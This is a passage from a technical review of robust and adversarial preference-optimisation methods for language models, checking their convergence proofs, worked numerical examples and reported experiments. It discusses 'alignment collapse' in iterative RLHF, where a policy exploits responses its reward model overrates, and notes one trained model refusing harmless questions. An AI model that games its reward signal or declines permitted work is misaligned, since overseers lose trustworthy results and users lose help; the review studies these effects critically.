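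The experiments used the seven-billion-parameter model Baichuan2 and three datasets. On safety-related questions from Baidu, the method won 50.4% of comparisons against DPO and lost 28.4%, with the language model ERNIE-3.5 as the judge. The margin depended on the judge. On a dataset of longer conversations, the method won 50% of comparisons against DPO and lost 42% with ERNIE-3.5 as the judge, but won 12% and lost 10% with a smaller reward model, which rated most comparisons as ties.

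The protagonist correctly ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs from the Baidu data, compared with 92.9% for DPO and 96.1% for a version of DPO retrained on AI-labelled responses. Its average margin was only half of DPO's, so a larger margin did not mean better ranking on these pairs.

The advantage almost disappeared on 250 live questions. Against DPO, the method had 13 wins, 11 losses and 203 ties, and both responses were bad in the other 23 cases. Its average human rating was 2.176 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.164 for DPO, a total difference of three rating points across all the questions.

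Wang and colleagues' proof does not support their claim that their method guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium. They treat the ratio between the two models' preferences as a constant, although it changes whenever either model trains. They then derive that the protagonist's reward forms an arithmetic progression, changing by the same amount in every round, and conclude that it converges because it is bounded. But an arithmetic progression can stay within bounds only if that amount is zero, so the proof covers only a reward that never changes, which rules out any improvement through training.

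According to a second theorem, convergence speeds up, but the theorem's inequality requires each increase in the reward to be at least as large as the one before, and a bounded reward cannot keep rising that way. A third theorem bounds the reward under sampling error and does not concern equilibrium.

Even a correct proof that the reward converges would not establish the claimed Nash equilibrium, in which neither model could gain by changing alone. The reward can level off for other reasons, such as a small learning rate or clipped weights. Wang and colleagues report no test for an equilibrium, such as freezing each model in turn and training the other for longer, as Farnia and Ozdaglar did with image generators.

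## Why alternating updates can cycle, and what can be proved about them

Ordinary training can fail to converge even in a game with a single equilibrium. In the standard example, the objective is $f(x,y)=xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are single numbers. The policy changes $x$ to lower $f$, and the opponent changes $y$ to raise it.

Suppose, for example, that the policy's answers differ from the golden ones only in length. Let $x$ be the excess length in hundreds of words, which is negative when the answers are too short, and let $y$ be the points the reward model deducts per hundred words. The golden answers then outscore the policy's by $xy$. As in the method of Cheng and colleagues, the policy is trained to reduce this gap and the reward model to increase it. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where the answers have the right length and the reward model deducts nothing for length.

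### The length game in numbers

Suppose the answers start 100 words too long and the reward model starts with no deduction, so $(x,y)=(1,0)$. If both players update at once with a step size of 0.1, the rule is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.1\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+0.1\,x_t.$$

The first two steps lead to (1, 0.1) and (0.99, 0.2). After about 16 steps the answers have the right length, but by then the deduction is near its peak of about 1.1, so the policy keeps shortening them. The reward model then starts to reward length, and the process repeats in reverse. Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005, so the path spirals outward. A smaller step size slows this growth but does not stop it. The distance grows by 37% per cycle with a step size of 0.1 and by 3% with 0.01.

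With alternating updates, the reward model responds to the policy's new length instead of its old one, which stops the growth. The quantity $x^2+y^2-0.1xy$ stays exactly constant, so the path is a nearly circular closed loop that takes about 63 steps to complete. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) shows that the players' strategies also stay bounded and cycle in higher-dimensional zero-sum games of this kind.

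Longer turns can bring the divergence back. While one player waits, the other's gradient in this game doesn't change, so $n$ steps of 0.1 amount to one step of $0.1n$. The path diverges once the effective step size exceeds 2, or more than 20 steps per turn. Cheng and colleagues let each player train for a whole epoch.

Extragradient steps converge. Each player takes a trial step, then goes back and takes the real step using the gradient at the trial point. From (1, 0), the trial step leads to (1, 0.1) and the real one to (0.99, 0.1). The distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% per step, but each step requires computing two gradients.

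A quadratic penalty also works if it is strong enough. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}x^2-\frac{\lambda}{2}y^2$ to the objective penalises both players for moving far from zero. Simultaneous steps of 0.1 then multiply the distance from zero by $\sqrt{(1-0.1\lambda)^2+0.01}$, which is below 1 for $\lambda$ between about 0.05 and about 20. At $\lambda=0.1$, the updates are identical to those of the extragradient method.

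| Training rule, step size 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 1.02 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, penalty weight 0.01 | 1.49 |
| Simultaneous, penalty weight 0.5 | 0.01 |

The penalty leaves the equilibrium in place only because it is centred on zero, where the equilibrium already is. If it pulled $x$ towards 1 with a weight of 0.5, the equilibrium would move to $x=0.2$, $y=0.4$. Similarly, the KL penalty in RLHF can give a game a unique equilibrium, but one shifted towards the reference policy.

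*Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) offers a more surprising remedy. One player steps against its own objective while the other steps normally, and then they swap. From (1, 0), the reward model first moves backwards, to $y=-0.1$. The policy then moves backwards, to $x=0.99$, while the reward model returns to zero. Each pair of steps therefore reduces the distance to the equilibrium by 1%. Shugart and Altschuler prove that plain gradient steps cannot converge in this game unless the step sizes vary over time, differ between the players and are sometimes negative. They also prove that such a schedule converges for convex-concave games in general, but their proof does not cover games between neural networks.

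### From the length game to GANs

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, study almost the same game, called the Dirac-GAN. The real data are always the number 0, the generator always outputs $\theta$, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a slope $\psi$. With a Wasserstein-type loss, the objective is exactly $\theta\psi$. They prove that simultaneous steps move away from the equilibrium at every learning rate. Even with infinitely small steps, the distance to the equilibrium stays constant, so reducing the step size doesn't make training converge. The cause is that nothing pushes the discriminator's slope back to zero when the generator matches the data.

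They then ask which GAN methods converge from a starting point near the equilibrium. The original GAN converges if the data and the generator's output spread smoothly over the whole space. This guarantee fails for images, which occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Wasserstein GANs can also fail to converge if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per turn. A Lipschitz bound would give an idealised version of Cheng and colleagues' game an equilibrium, but such a bound evidently does not ensure that alternating training reaches it.

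Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs or penalising its steepness around the data restores local convergence. In the length game, the steepness penalty corresponds to a penalty on $y$ alone. With a weight of 0.5, it shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by about 2% per step on average and leaves the equilibrium at zero. Because text is discrete, steepness can't be measured on it directly, so a reward model would need the penalty on its internal representation of the text.

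### Average and last iterate

The alternating path circles the equilibrium, so the average of its points lies close to it. After 1,000 steps in the length game, the average excess length is within 0.01 of zero and the average deduction within 0.02, although the current pair is no closer to equilibrium than at the start. The errors in these averages shrink in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves this rate for games whose objective is linear in each player's choice, when the algorithm outputs the average of all its iterates.

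Proofs of such results often bound a player's regret, which is the player's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Bailey and colleagues prove that the regret of a player using alternating gradient steps stays bounded however the opponent behaves. The average regret per step therefore goes to zero as the number of steps grows, which moves the players' average strategies towards equilibrium.

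A developer normally releases the last model, so a theorem about the average iterate doesn't cover it. Convergence of the last iterate is a stronger property, and the last iterate can converge more slowly than the average. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (2020) proves a gap between the two rates for smooth convex-concave problems.

It is also unclear what to average. Shugart and Altschuler point out that averaging the weights of GANs can produce nonsensical models. However, *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) motivates averaging theoretically and notes that others had already used moving averages of GAN weights successfully. A moving average mostly combines recent, similar networks, which is probably why it can work where averaging a whole run would not.

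Saving many checkpoints of a language model and picking one at random for each response averages the policies exactly. The mixture may still disappoint users. In the length game, its answers would have the right length on average, but most would be much too long or much too short.

### Sion's theorem and neural networks

The length game satisfies the conditions of the main existence theorem if both numbers have to stay between −1 and 1, and it cycles anyway. Sion's minimax theorem, from 1958, covers a continuous function $f$ and two convex sets $X$ and $Y$, where $X$ is also closed and bounded. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) If $f$ is quasi-convex in $x$ and quasi-concave in $y$, then

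$$\min_{x\in X}\ \sup_{y\in Y} f(x,y)=\sup_{y\in Y}\ \min_{x\in X} f(x,y).$$

Quasi-convexity means that, for the minimising player, no point on the line segment between two choices is worse than the worse of the two. Quasi-concavity is the same condition for the maximising player. If $Y$ is also closed and bounded, the game has a Nash equilibrium.

A game over all possible policies often meets these conditions, as the idealised game between a policy and a Lipschitz reward model did, but in training the game is played over a network's weights. Limits on the weights can make their set closed and bounded, and the usual networks are continuous, but quasi-convexity fails. For example, suppose a network outputs the product of two weights, $w_1w_2$, and the loss is the squared distance of that output from 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of 0, but their midpoint (0, 0) gives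 a loss of 1.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) shows that this doesn't always prevent convergence. It studies games that are well behaved in the networks' outputs but not in their weights. It proves that if two-layer networks have random initial weights and are wide enough, alternating gradient steps reach an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The proof shows that the weights stay close to their starting values throughout training. In that region, changes in the weights can still move the outputs in every direction, so the game's good behaviour in the outputs carries over to the weights.

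The theorem's conditions are far from those of language models. The required width grows roughly as $n^3/d$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the dimension of the inputs. With 20,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, this is about two billion hidden units, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also requires a loss that is strongly convex (curved by at least a fixed amount everywhere) in each player's outputs, so the loss can't be just the difference between two average scores. A KL penalty is strongly convex in the policy's probabilities, but a language model outputs unnormalised scores called logits, and the penalty isn't convex in those.

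### Games without equilibria and equilibria that are hard to find

A game may have no Nash equilibrium if its loss is not convex in the policy's choice and concave in the opponent's. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives an example in which both players pick a number between 0 and 1 and the loss is $(x-y)^2$. The policy lowers the loss by matching the opponent, and the opponent raises it by moving away, so no pair of choices is stable, just as in the game of short and long answers.

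The GAN example of Farnia and Ozdaglar, in which the generator cannot match the spread of the data, has the same problem. Their theorem covers the original GAN as well as Wasserstein versions, so the problem does not depend on one particular loss. They propose a weaker target, the proximal equilibrium, which lets the discriminator respond when the generator changes but penalises it for moving far. In Wasserstein GANs, the best generator is always part of such an equilibrium. A weaker target also fits their experiments, in which trained GANs produced realistic images without reaching a Nash equilibrium. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) reports the same result.

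Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan define a related target, the local minimax point, for games in which the opponent moves second. At such a point, the opponent cannot gain from a small change, and the policy cannot gain from one either once the opponent has made a small adjustment in reply. They illustrate it with

$$f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$$

at the point (0, 0). If the policy moves to $x=0.1$ and the opponent stays put, $f$ falls to −0.01, so the point is not a Nash equilibrium. But the opponent's best reply is $y=0.25$, which raises $f$ to 0.0525, so the policy should have stayed.

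In this example, with very small steps, training settles at (0, 0) if the opponent learns faster than the policy, circles if they learn at the same rate and spirals away if the opponent learns more slowly. More generally, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan prove that as the opponent's relative speed grows without limit, the points where training can stably settle are exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the objective has no curvature in some direction the opponent can move. The length game is degenerate in this way, and Mescheder and colleagues found that a faster discriminator did not help in their game. Some games may also have no local minimax points.

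The guarantee is better when the opponent finds its best reply almost exactly at every step. For this case, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan prove that gradient descent on the policy approaches a stationary point of the worst-case loss, where the gradient is zero but which need not be the best point. The error in this result depends on how far the opponent falls short of its best reply. If the deduction in the length game cannot exceed 1, a fully trained reward model sets it to 1 immediately. The policy then shortens its answers by ten words per step, reaches the right length in ten steps and stays within one step of it.

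No method can be fast on every game with irregular curvature, even when the target is only a local equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding an approximate local equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method, and it includes finding Nash equilibria in ordinary matrix games. They also prove, without relying on unproven assumptions, that an algorithm that uses only the objective's values and gradients can need exponentially many evaluations. By contrast, the number of gradients needed to find an approximate local minimum of a single loss grows only in proportion to the accuracy required.

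Their proof relied on constraints that tie the players' choices together, which most training does not have. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that the problem can be hard even when the objective is linear in each player's choice, if the two players face different constraints of this kind. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, then showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard in the more natural case where each player can pick any numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the other picks. A game between two networks with clipped weights has this form.

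Bernasconi and Castiglioni connect the result to cycling. Gradient descent on one loss lowers that loss with every sufficiently small step, so it cannot return to where it started. Two players with opposing objectives generally have no single quantity that every step lowers. These are worst-case theorems, so they don't establish whether the games that arise in training language models are among the hard ones.

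### Retraining a reward model on the policy's own outputs

Ordinary iterated RLHF also has two players, but their objectives are not opposed. The reward model is trained to predict preferences on the policy's latest responses, and the policy is trained to score highly. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this loop can still go wrong, because the policy determines the data that the reward model learns from and ordinary training does not account for that influence.

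They treat the policy as the leader in a Stackelberg game. Let $J$ be the RLHF objective, $\theta$ the policy's parameters, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the reward-model parameters that retraining on this policy's responses would produce. The full gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{ordinary gradient}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

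Standard RLHF uses only the ordinary gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The steering term accounts for how a change in the policy alters the data used in the next retraining, which changes the reward model and therefore the policy's score. Without this term, the result is what Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits responses that the reward model overrates and retraining on those responses reinforces the errors.

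Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the missing term to each response's reward. In the simplest case, the adjusted reward is

$$r(x,y)-\gamma\,\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $U$ is the response's true value and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose $\gamma=0.5$ and the squared gradient is 1. A response that scores 2.0 but is worth 1.2 drops to 1.6, while one that scores 1.5 but is worth 1.9 rises to 1.7 and overtakes it. Since $U$ is normally unknown, a second version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If the update lowered the score for a response, the reward model was probably overrating it.

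The derivation doesn't prove that foresight makes a policy better aligned. The full objective is still the reward model's score, so a policy that maximised it exactly would also be rewarded for producing data that make the reward model give higher scores. The practical version avoids much of this problem because it accounts only for how training on a response would change that response's own score.

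In a simulation with 50-dimensional responses, only three dimensions affected the true value, and the reward model was linear but the true value was not. Under standard training, the policy drifted into the 47 irrelevant dimensions and its true value fell. With the correction, the policy came close to the best response. Gauthier and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this setting, standard training converges to a single point that is worse than the best available. Collapse therefore need not involve cycling, and a training run that has converged may still have produced a poor policy.

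Simpler remedies also worked in a second simulation, which used a small neural network as the reward model. Widening its two layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping all past data instead of the latest 50 samples let standard training approach the optimum. Keeping 500 samples did not reliably help. The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, but it was not at any of the 81 points checked during training.

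The language-model experiment was small. It trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps on responses of at most 32 tokens, and updated only the last layer of the reward model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the version with access to true preferences beat standard training in 63.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. The version that estimates the error won 54.6%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The reported one-sided p-value for that result is 0.029, so a two-sided test would give about 0.057.

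The "true" preferences were the probabilities that a frozen copy of the policy's starting model assigned to each response. The correction may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, as a KL penalty does. A comparison with the untrained starting model would help test this, but Gauthier and colleagues report win rates only among the three trained policies. Some of the wins may also come from caution, because the judge's instructions penalise false statements but not refusals. In the sample answers, the better-scoring version sometimes declines to answer harmless questions, such as what percentage of the brain people use.

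## Worst-case training distributions computed by formula

When the opponent only reweights training pairs, a short formula can replace a separate opponent network. For any given policy, each pair's loss is known, and the formula gives the weights that maximise the average loss. Substituting the formula into the objective leaves a single worst-case loss, which the developer can minimise like any other.

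Computing the worst-case weights by formula removes the usual cause of cycling, because only the policy still learns. By Danskin's theorem, the developer can compute these weights, hold them constant and take a gradient step on the policy. With small enough steps, the worst-case loss keeps falling, although training may stop at a poor solution.

### Exponential weights from a KL limit

Suppose the opponent gives pair $i$ the weight $p_i$, and the KL divergence between its weights and equal weights may not exceed a radius $\rho$. With $n$ pairs and losses $\ell_i$, its problem is

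$$\max_{p}\ \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i\log(n\,p_i)\le\rho,\qquad \sum_i p_i=1.$$

Attach a multiplier $\tau$ to the first constraint and $\mu$ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives

$$\ell_i-\tau\big(\log(n\,p_i)+1\big)-\mu=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

The multiplier $\mu$ only makes the weights sum to 1. The multiplier $\tau$ acts as a temperature, and lowering it shifts more weight to high losses. A larger radius means a lower temperature.

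For example, if three preference pairs have losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.3 and the temperature is 0.5, dividing each loss by the temperature and exponentiating gives 1.22, 2.72 and 13.46. These normalise to weights of 0.07, 0.16 and 0.77, which raise the average loss from 0.63 under equal weights to 1.09. The KL divergence of these weights from equal weights is 0.42, and no other weights within that divergence give a higher average loss.

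### KLDPO and Dr. DPO weight pairs in opposite directions

Xu and colleagues use these weights in a method called KLDPO. At each step, it computes the DPO loss of each pair in a batch, weights the losses by the formula and updates the policy on the weighted loss.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also start from a KL limit when they derive Dr. DPO. However, they let the weights maximise $\log\sigma(\text{margin})$, which is the negative of the loss. The sign in the exponent therefore changes:

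$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big),\qquad w_i\propto e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}.$$

Here $\beta'$ is the temperature, with a default of 1. The table gives the weights for the three example pairs.

| Loss of the pair | DPO | KLDPO, temperature 0.5 | Dr. DPO, temperature 0.5 | Dr. DPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
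| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Weighted average | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

Wu and colleagues intend Dr. DPO to give high-loss pairs less weight, because a flipped label usually produces a high loss and the lower weight limits the damage. This weighting is the best case for the policy within the KL limit, although they call it a worst case. In their illustration, two pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and Dr. DPO multiplies these by about 2.0 and 0.0.

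At the default temperature, $e^{-\ell_i}$ is the probability that the policy's margin assigns to the label, so Dr. DPO maximises the average of these probabilities. DPO maximises the average of their logarithms, which penalises confident mistakes much more. If the policy ranks a pair against its label by a margin of 3, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.95 under DPO, up from 0.5 at a margin of zero. Under Dr. DPO, the weight is 0.045, down from 0.25, before a scaling factor that all pairs share. Pairs whose labels strongly contradict the policy therefore have almost no influence under Dr. DPO.

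Dr. DPO's weights and policy both lower the same quantity, the weighted loss plus $\beta'$ times the KL distance, so there are no opposing objectives that could cause the cycling Chu and colleagues criticise in adversarial methods. The more plausible risk is that the policy wrongly ranks a set of correctly labelled pairs early in training, which lowers their weights, and the remaining pairs never correct the error.

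Wu and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any distribution within the KL limit, bounds the expected loss by the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. This can't be right as stated, because the original data are within the limit and their average loss can be well above the Dr. DPO loss. In the example with a temperature of 0.5, the original data have an average loss of 0.63, while the Dr. DPO loss is 0.43. The inequality does hold for Dr. DPO's own weights, which give an average loss of 0.29.

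To test resistance to label noise, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data after randomly flipping up to 40% of the labels. With no added flips, Dr. DPO ranked 66.2% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 63.6% for DPO. With 40% flipped, Dr. DPO reached 58.8%, DPO 55.2%, and a method that corrects for an assumed flip rate 57.1%. When GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with the dataset's preferred ones, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% with the original labels to 61.7% with 40% flipped. Noisier labels should not improve a policy, so small differences in these win rates are not very reliable. The training and test pairs came from the same dataset, so the results don't show how well the method works for new users.

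### Moving pairs instead of reweighting them

KLDPO's opponent can only reweight pairs already in the data. WDPO, also from Xu and colleagues, limits the opponent by Wasserstein distance, so the opponent can also move pairs to points the data do not cover.

Let $g_i$ be the slope of pair $i$'s loss with respect to its inputs. Moving the pair a short distance $\delta_i$ in the steepest direction raises its loss by about $g_i\delta_i$. If the root-mean-square distance may not exceed $\rho$, the opponent does best by moving each pair in proportion to its slope. The average loss then rises by about

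$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

If the loss has slopes of 3 and 4 at two pairs and the radius is 0.1, the opponent moves the pairs by 0.085 and 0.113 and raises the average loss by 0.35. WDPO adds this increase to the DPO loss as a penalty, so it trains a policy whose loss changes little when its inputs change slightly.

The penalty only approximates the Wasserstein worst case. Xu and colleagues justify it with a theorem by Gao and colleagues, which assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset size $n$ grows. But the difference between labellers and future users does not shrink with more data. The loss has no slope with respect to discrete text, so WDPO measures slopes at the embedding layer, where each token is a vector of numbers. The moved points need not correspond to any real text.

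Xu and colleagues also replace the root-mean-square slope in the penalty with the mean square, which is easier to compute on small batches. They justify this as an upper bound, but it is one only if the mean square is at least 1. With slopes of 0.1 and 0.2 and a radius of 0.1, the change reduces the penalty from 0.016 to 0.0025.

### What the theorems for KLDPO and WDPO cover

Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters of log-linear policies trained with robust DPO converge at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$. They first show that, with high probability, the worst-case loss on $n$ sampled pairs is within an amount proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ of its true value. The loss is strongly convex for these policies, so the gap in loss bounds the squared distance between parameters, and the distance itself shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. Ordinary DPO has a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, and they leave open whether robust DPO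 can match it.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) proves that the squared error of both KLDPO and WDPO shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of samples. This matches ordinary DPO's rate, so the slower rate proved earlier came from the proof technique, and robustness does not require it. The paper proves the same rate for its own method, DRO-REBEL, which fits differences in reward by regression. These results also assume log-linear policies.

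The constants in the original bounds are large. If parameter vectors have length at most 1, two of them are never more than 2 apart, so WDPO's bound on their distance is informative only when it is below 2. With $\beta=0.1$ and a coverage constant of 0.1, this requires more than about 27 million pairs at 95% confidence. KLDPO's bound requires a number of pairs proportional to $e^{L/\tau}$, where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $\tau$ is the lowest temperature. With $L=1$ and $\tau=0.005$, a temperature that Xu and colleagues use, this factor is $e^{200}$.

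Both theorems also assume coverage, meaning that under every distribution the opponent can choose, the differences between preferred and rejected responses vary in all feature directions. This rules out large radii, because with a large radius the opponent could put all its weight on one pair, which covers only one direction.

A fast rate means only that the trained policy quickly approaches the best policy for the chosen ambiguity set. The set may still exclude future users, and the policy may not suit them.

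The KLDPO algorithm also differs from its theorem by fixing the temperature instead of the radius. If training halves all three example losses, a temperature of 0.5 gives weights of 0.17, 0.26 and 0.57, and the corresponding radius falls from 0.42 to 0.13. The policy therefore trains against smaller shifts as its losses become more alike. The algorithm computes the weights from one batch of 64 or 128 pairs, so they represent the worst case within that batch, not within the whole dataset.

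### Tests with changed preferences

Unlike Wu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues tested a change in preferences. They trained GPT-2 on pairs labelled by a mixture of two rewards, one for expressing fear and one for anger, weighted mostly towards fear. They then shifted the evaluation mixture towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and deteriorated as the evaluation moved away from it, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed fairly stable and did better under the shift. This is good evidence that the methods can work as intended, although a shift along a single known direction is much simpler than a change of users.

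In another test, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on equal mixtures of two objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, and evaluated it on five objectives, including three that it had not trained on. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five, but the paper reports no error bars.

The largest gains came on standard benchmarks. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO scored 0.75 on instruction following, compared with 0.62 for DPO, and 0.22 on mathematics, compared with 0.03. It scored lower than DPO on multistep reasoning, at 0.36 compared with 0.44. These benchmarks measure skills, so they are weak evidence about how KLDPO performs when preferences change. DPO's mathematics score of 0.03 was below the 0.08 it reached with a three-billion-parameter model, which suggests that DPO training damaged an existing skill. Xu and colleagues do not report the starting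 model's scores, so KLDPO may have improved the model's mathematics or damaged it less than DPO did. They did not run WDPO at this size because it needs two gradient computations per step.

The temperatures in these runs were very low. With $\beta=0.01$, as in the Llama experiments, a gain of 10 in the preferred response's relative log-probability lowers a pair's loss from 0.69 to 0.64. At a temperature of 0.005, that drop in loss reduces the pair's weight by a factor of about 17,000. Each update may therefore depend on only a few of the 128 pairs in the batch.

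### An opponent that changes only the preference probabilities

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that these ambiguity sets make training too cautious. An opponent that can change the whole distribution may give more weight to rare prompts and responses, and the policy then performs worse on common ones. Developers can choose which prompts and responses to collect, but collecting more data does not remove disagreement and error in the labels. The paper's method, DPO-PRO, therefore lets the opponent change only the probability that one response is preferred to the other.

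Let $q$ be the estimated probability that labellers prefer the first response. The opponent may choose any probability $p$ with $(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$, and it moves $p$ as far as it can against the policy's current ranking. If the policy favours the first response, the result is

$$\hat p=\max\big\{0,\ q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\}.$$

Unless $\hat p$ reaches 0 or 1, this is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ times the absolute margin to DPO's loss. The penalty is largest when labellers are evenly divided.

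Suppose that 73% of labellers prefer the first response and $\rho=0.1$. The opponent lowers this probability to 59%, which reduces the best margin from 1.0 to 0.36. If only 55% prefer the first response, the opponent can reverse the majority, so the best margin is zero. DPO-PRO treats every pair with a majority below about 65% as a tie when $\rho=0.1$, and below about 54% when $\rho=0.008$.

For a single pair, this game has a Nash equilibrium in which the opponent picks the permitted probability closest to one half and the policy's margin matches it. The result does not extend to a whole network, because a network cannot set each pair's margin independently. Kim and colleagues prove that their gradient is exact and that the penalty is equivalent to the worst case, but they give no convergence rate or regret bound.

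DPO-PRO needs more than one vote per pair, or a probability from a judge model. With a single vote, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the opponent cannot change it, so DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Developers can avoid this by replacing 1 with a slightly lower number, but every pair then has the same uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on the UltraFeedback prompts, with preference probabilities from a reward model. To add noise, they mixed each probability with the probability of the opposite preference, as if a given share of the labels had flipped. The table shows how often the same reward model scored the policy's response above the dataset's preferred one.

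| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 27.7% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 23.2% | 24.1% |

At 30% noise, both DPO and Dr. DPO beat all three versions of DPO-PRO on this measure, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO wins at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Dr. DPO was best at 0% and 30% noise, and DPO-PRO only at 60%.

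The 60% setting is also unusual because most labels favour the worse response. Dr. DPO gives less weight to the minority of labels, which are the correct ones here, and it had the lowest win rate. For DPO-PRO, every mixed probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so a radius of 0.1 makes every pair a tie, and the untrained reference policy minimises the robust loss exactly. The best result at this noise level may therefore come from learning almost nothing, which is sensible when most labels are wrong. Kim and colleagues do not report the starting model's win rate, which would help test this.

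In another experiment, Llama 3 wrote reward functions for a health programme that allocates a limited number of phone calls to mothers. With clean labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons with the training data's reward functions, Dr. DPO won 40.0% and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of the labels flipped, the order reversed, and DPO won 45.0%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. DPO-PRO's caution can explain why it did worst with clean labels, but not why noise almost doubled its win rate, so the comparison is probably unreliable.

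### A classifier that limits the weight of outliers

A pair may have a high loss because its label is wrong, because it comes from an unusual user, or because it is too ambiguous for any policy to predict the label well. If labellers split evenly on a pair, its average loss cannot fall below 0.69. Exponential weights emphasise all of these pairs, including those the policy can learn nothing from.

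Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, address this with a classifier. They are concerned with datasets that mix human-preferred responses with synthetic ones. Their method, DoRA, trains small BERT classifiers to estimate how likely each response is to come from the preferred set. From these estimates it computes a calibration factor $\tilde h_i$ for each training example, which multiplies the loss before the exponential weighting:

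$$p_i\propto e^{\tilde h_i\,\ell_i/\tau}.$$

Suppose the three example pairs have factors of 1, 1 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights become 0.22, 0.48 and 0.30, where the last is the hardest pair's weight, down from 0.77. The factor also multiplies that pair's gradient, which reduces its effective weight to 0.06, about the same as under Dr. DPO. A hard pair with a high factor would keep its large weight.

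Zhu and colleagues prove that $T$ steps of gradient descent on this objective bring the loss within an amount proportional to $1/T$ of its minimum. The proof requires a loss that is convex and smooth in the policy's parameters, so it does not apply to language models. For other losses, they expect DoRA to converge much as the underlying method does, but they do not prove it.

Their ablation gives the clearest evidence of excessive caution. They applied plain exponential weights, without the classifier, to several training methods that use four responses per prompt. The policy was Mistral-7B, and GPT-4o compared its responses with the datasets' preferred responses on 400 prompts.

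| Method and task | No weighting | Worst-case weights | Classifier only | Both (DoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, dialogue | 75.0% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO, summaries | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
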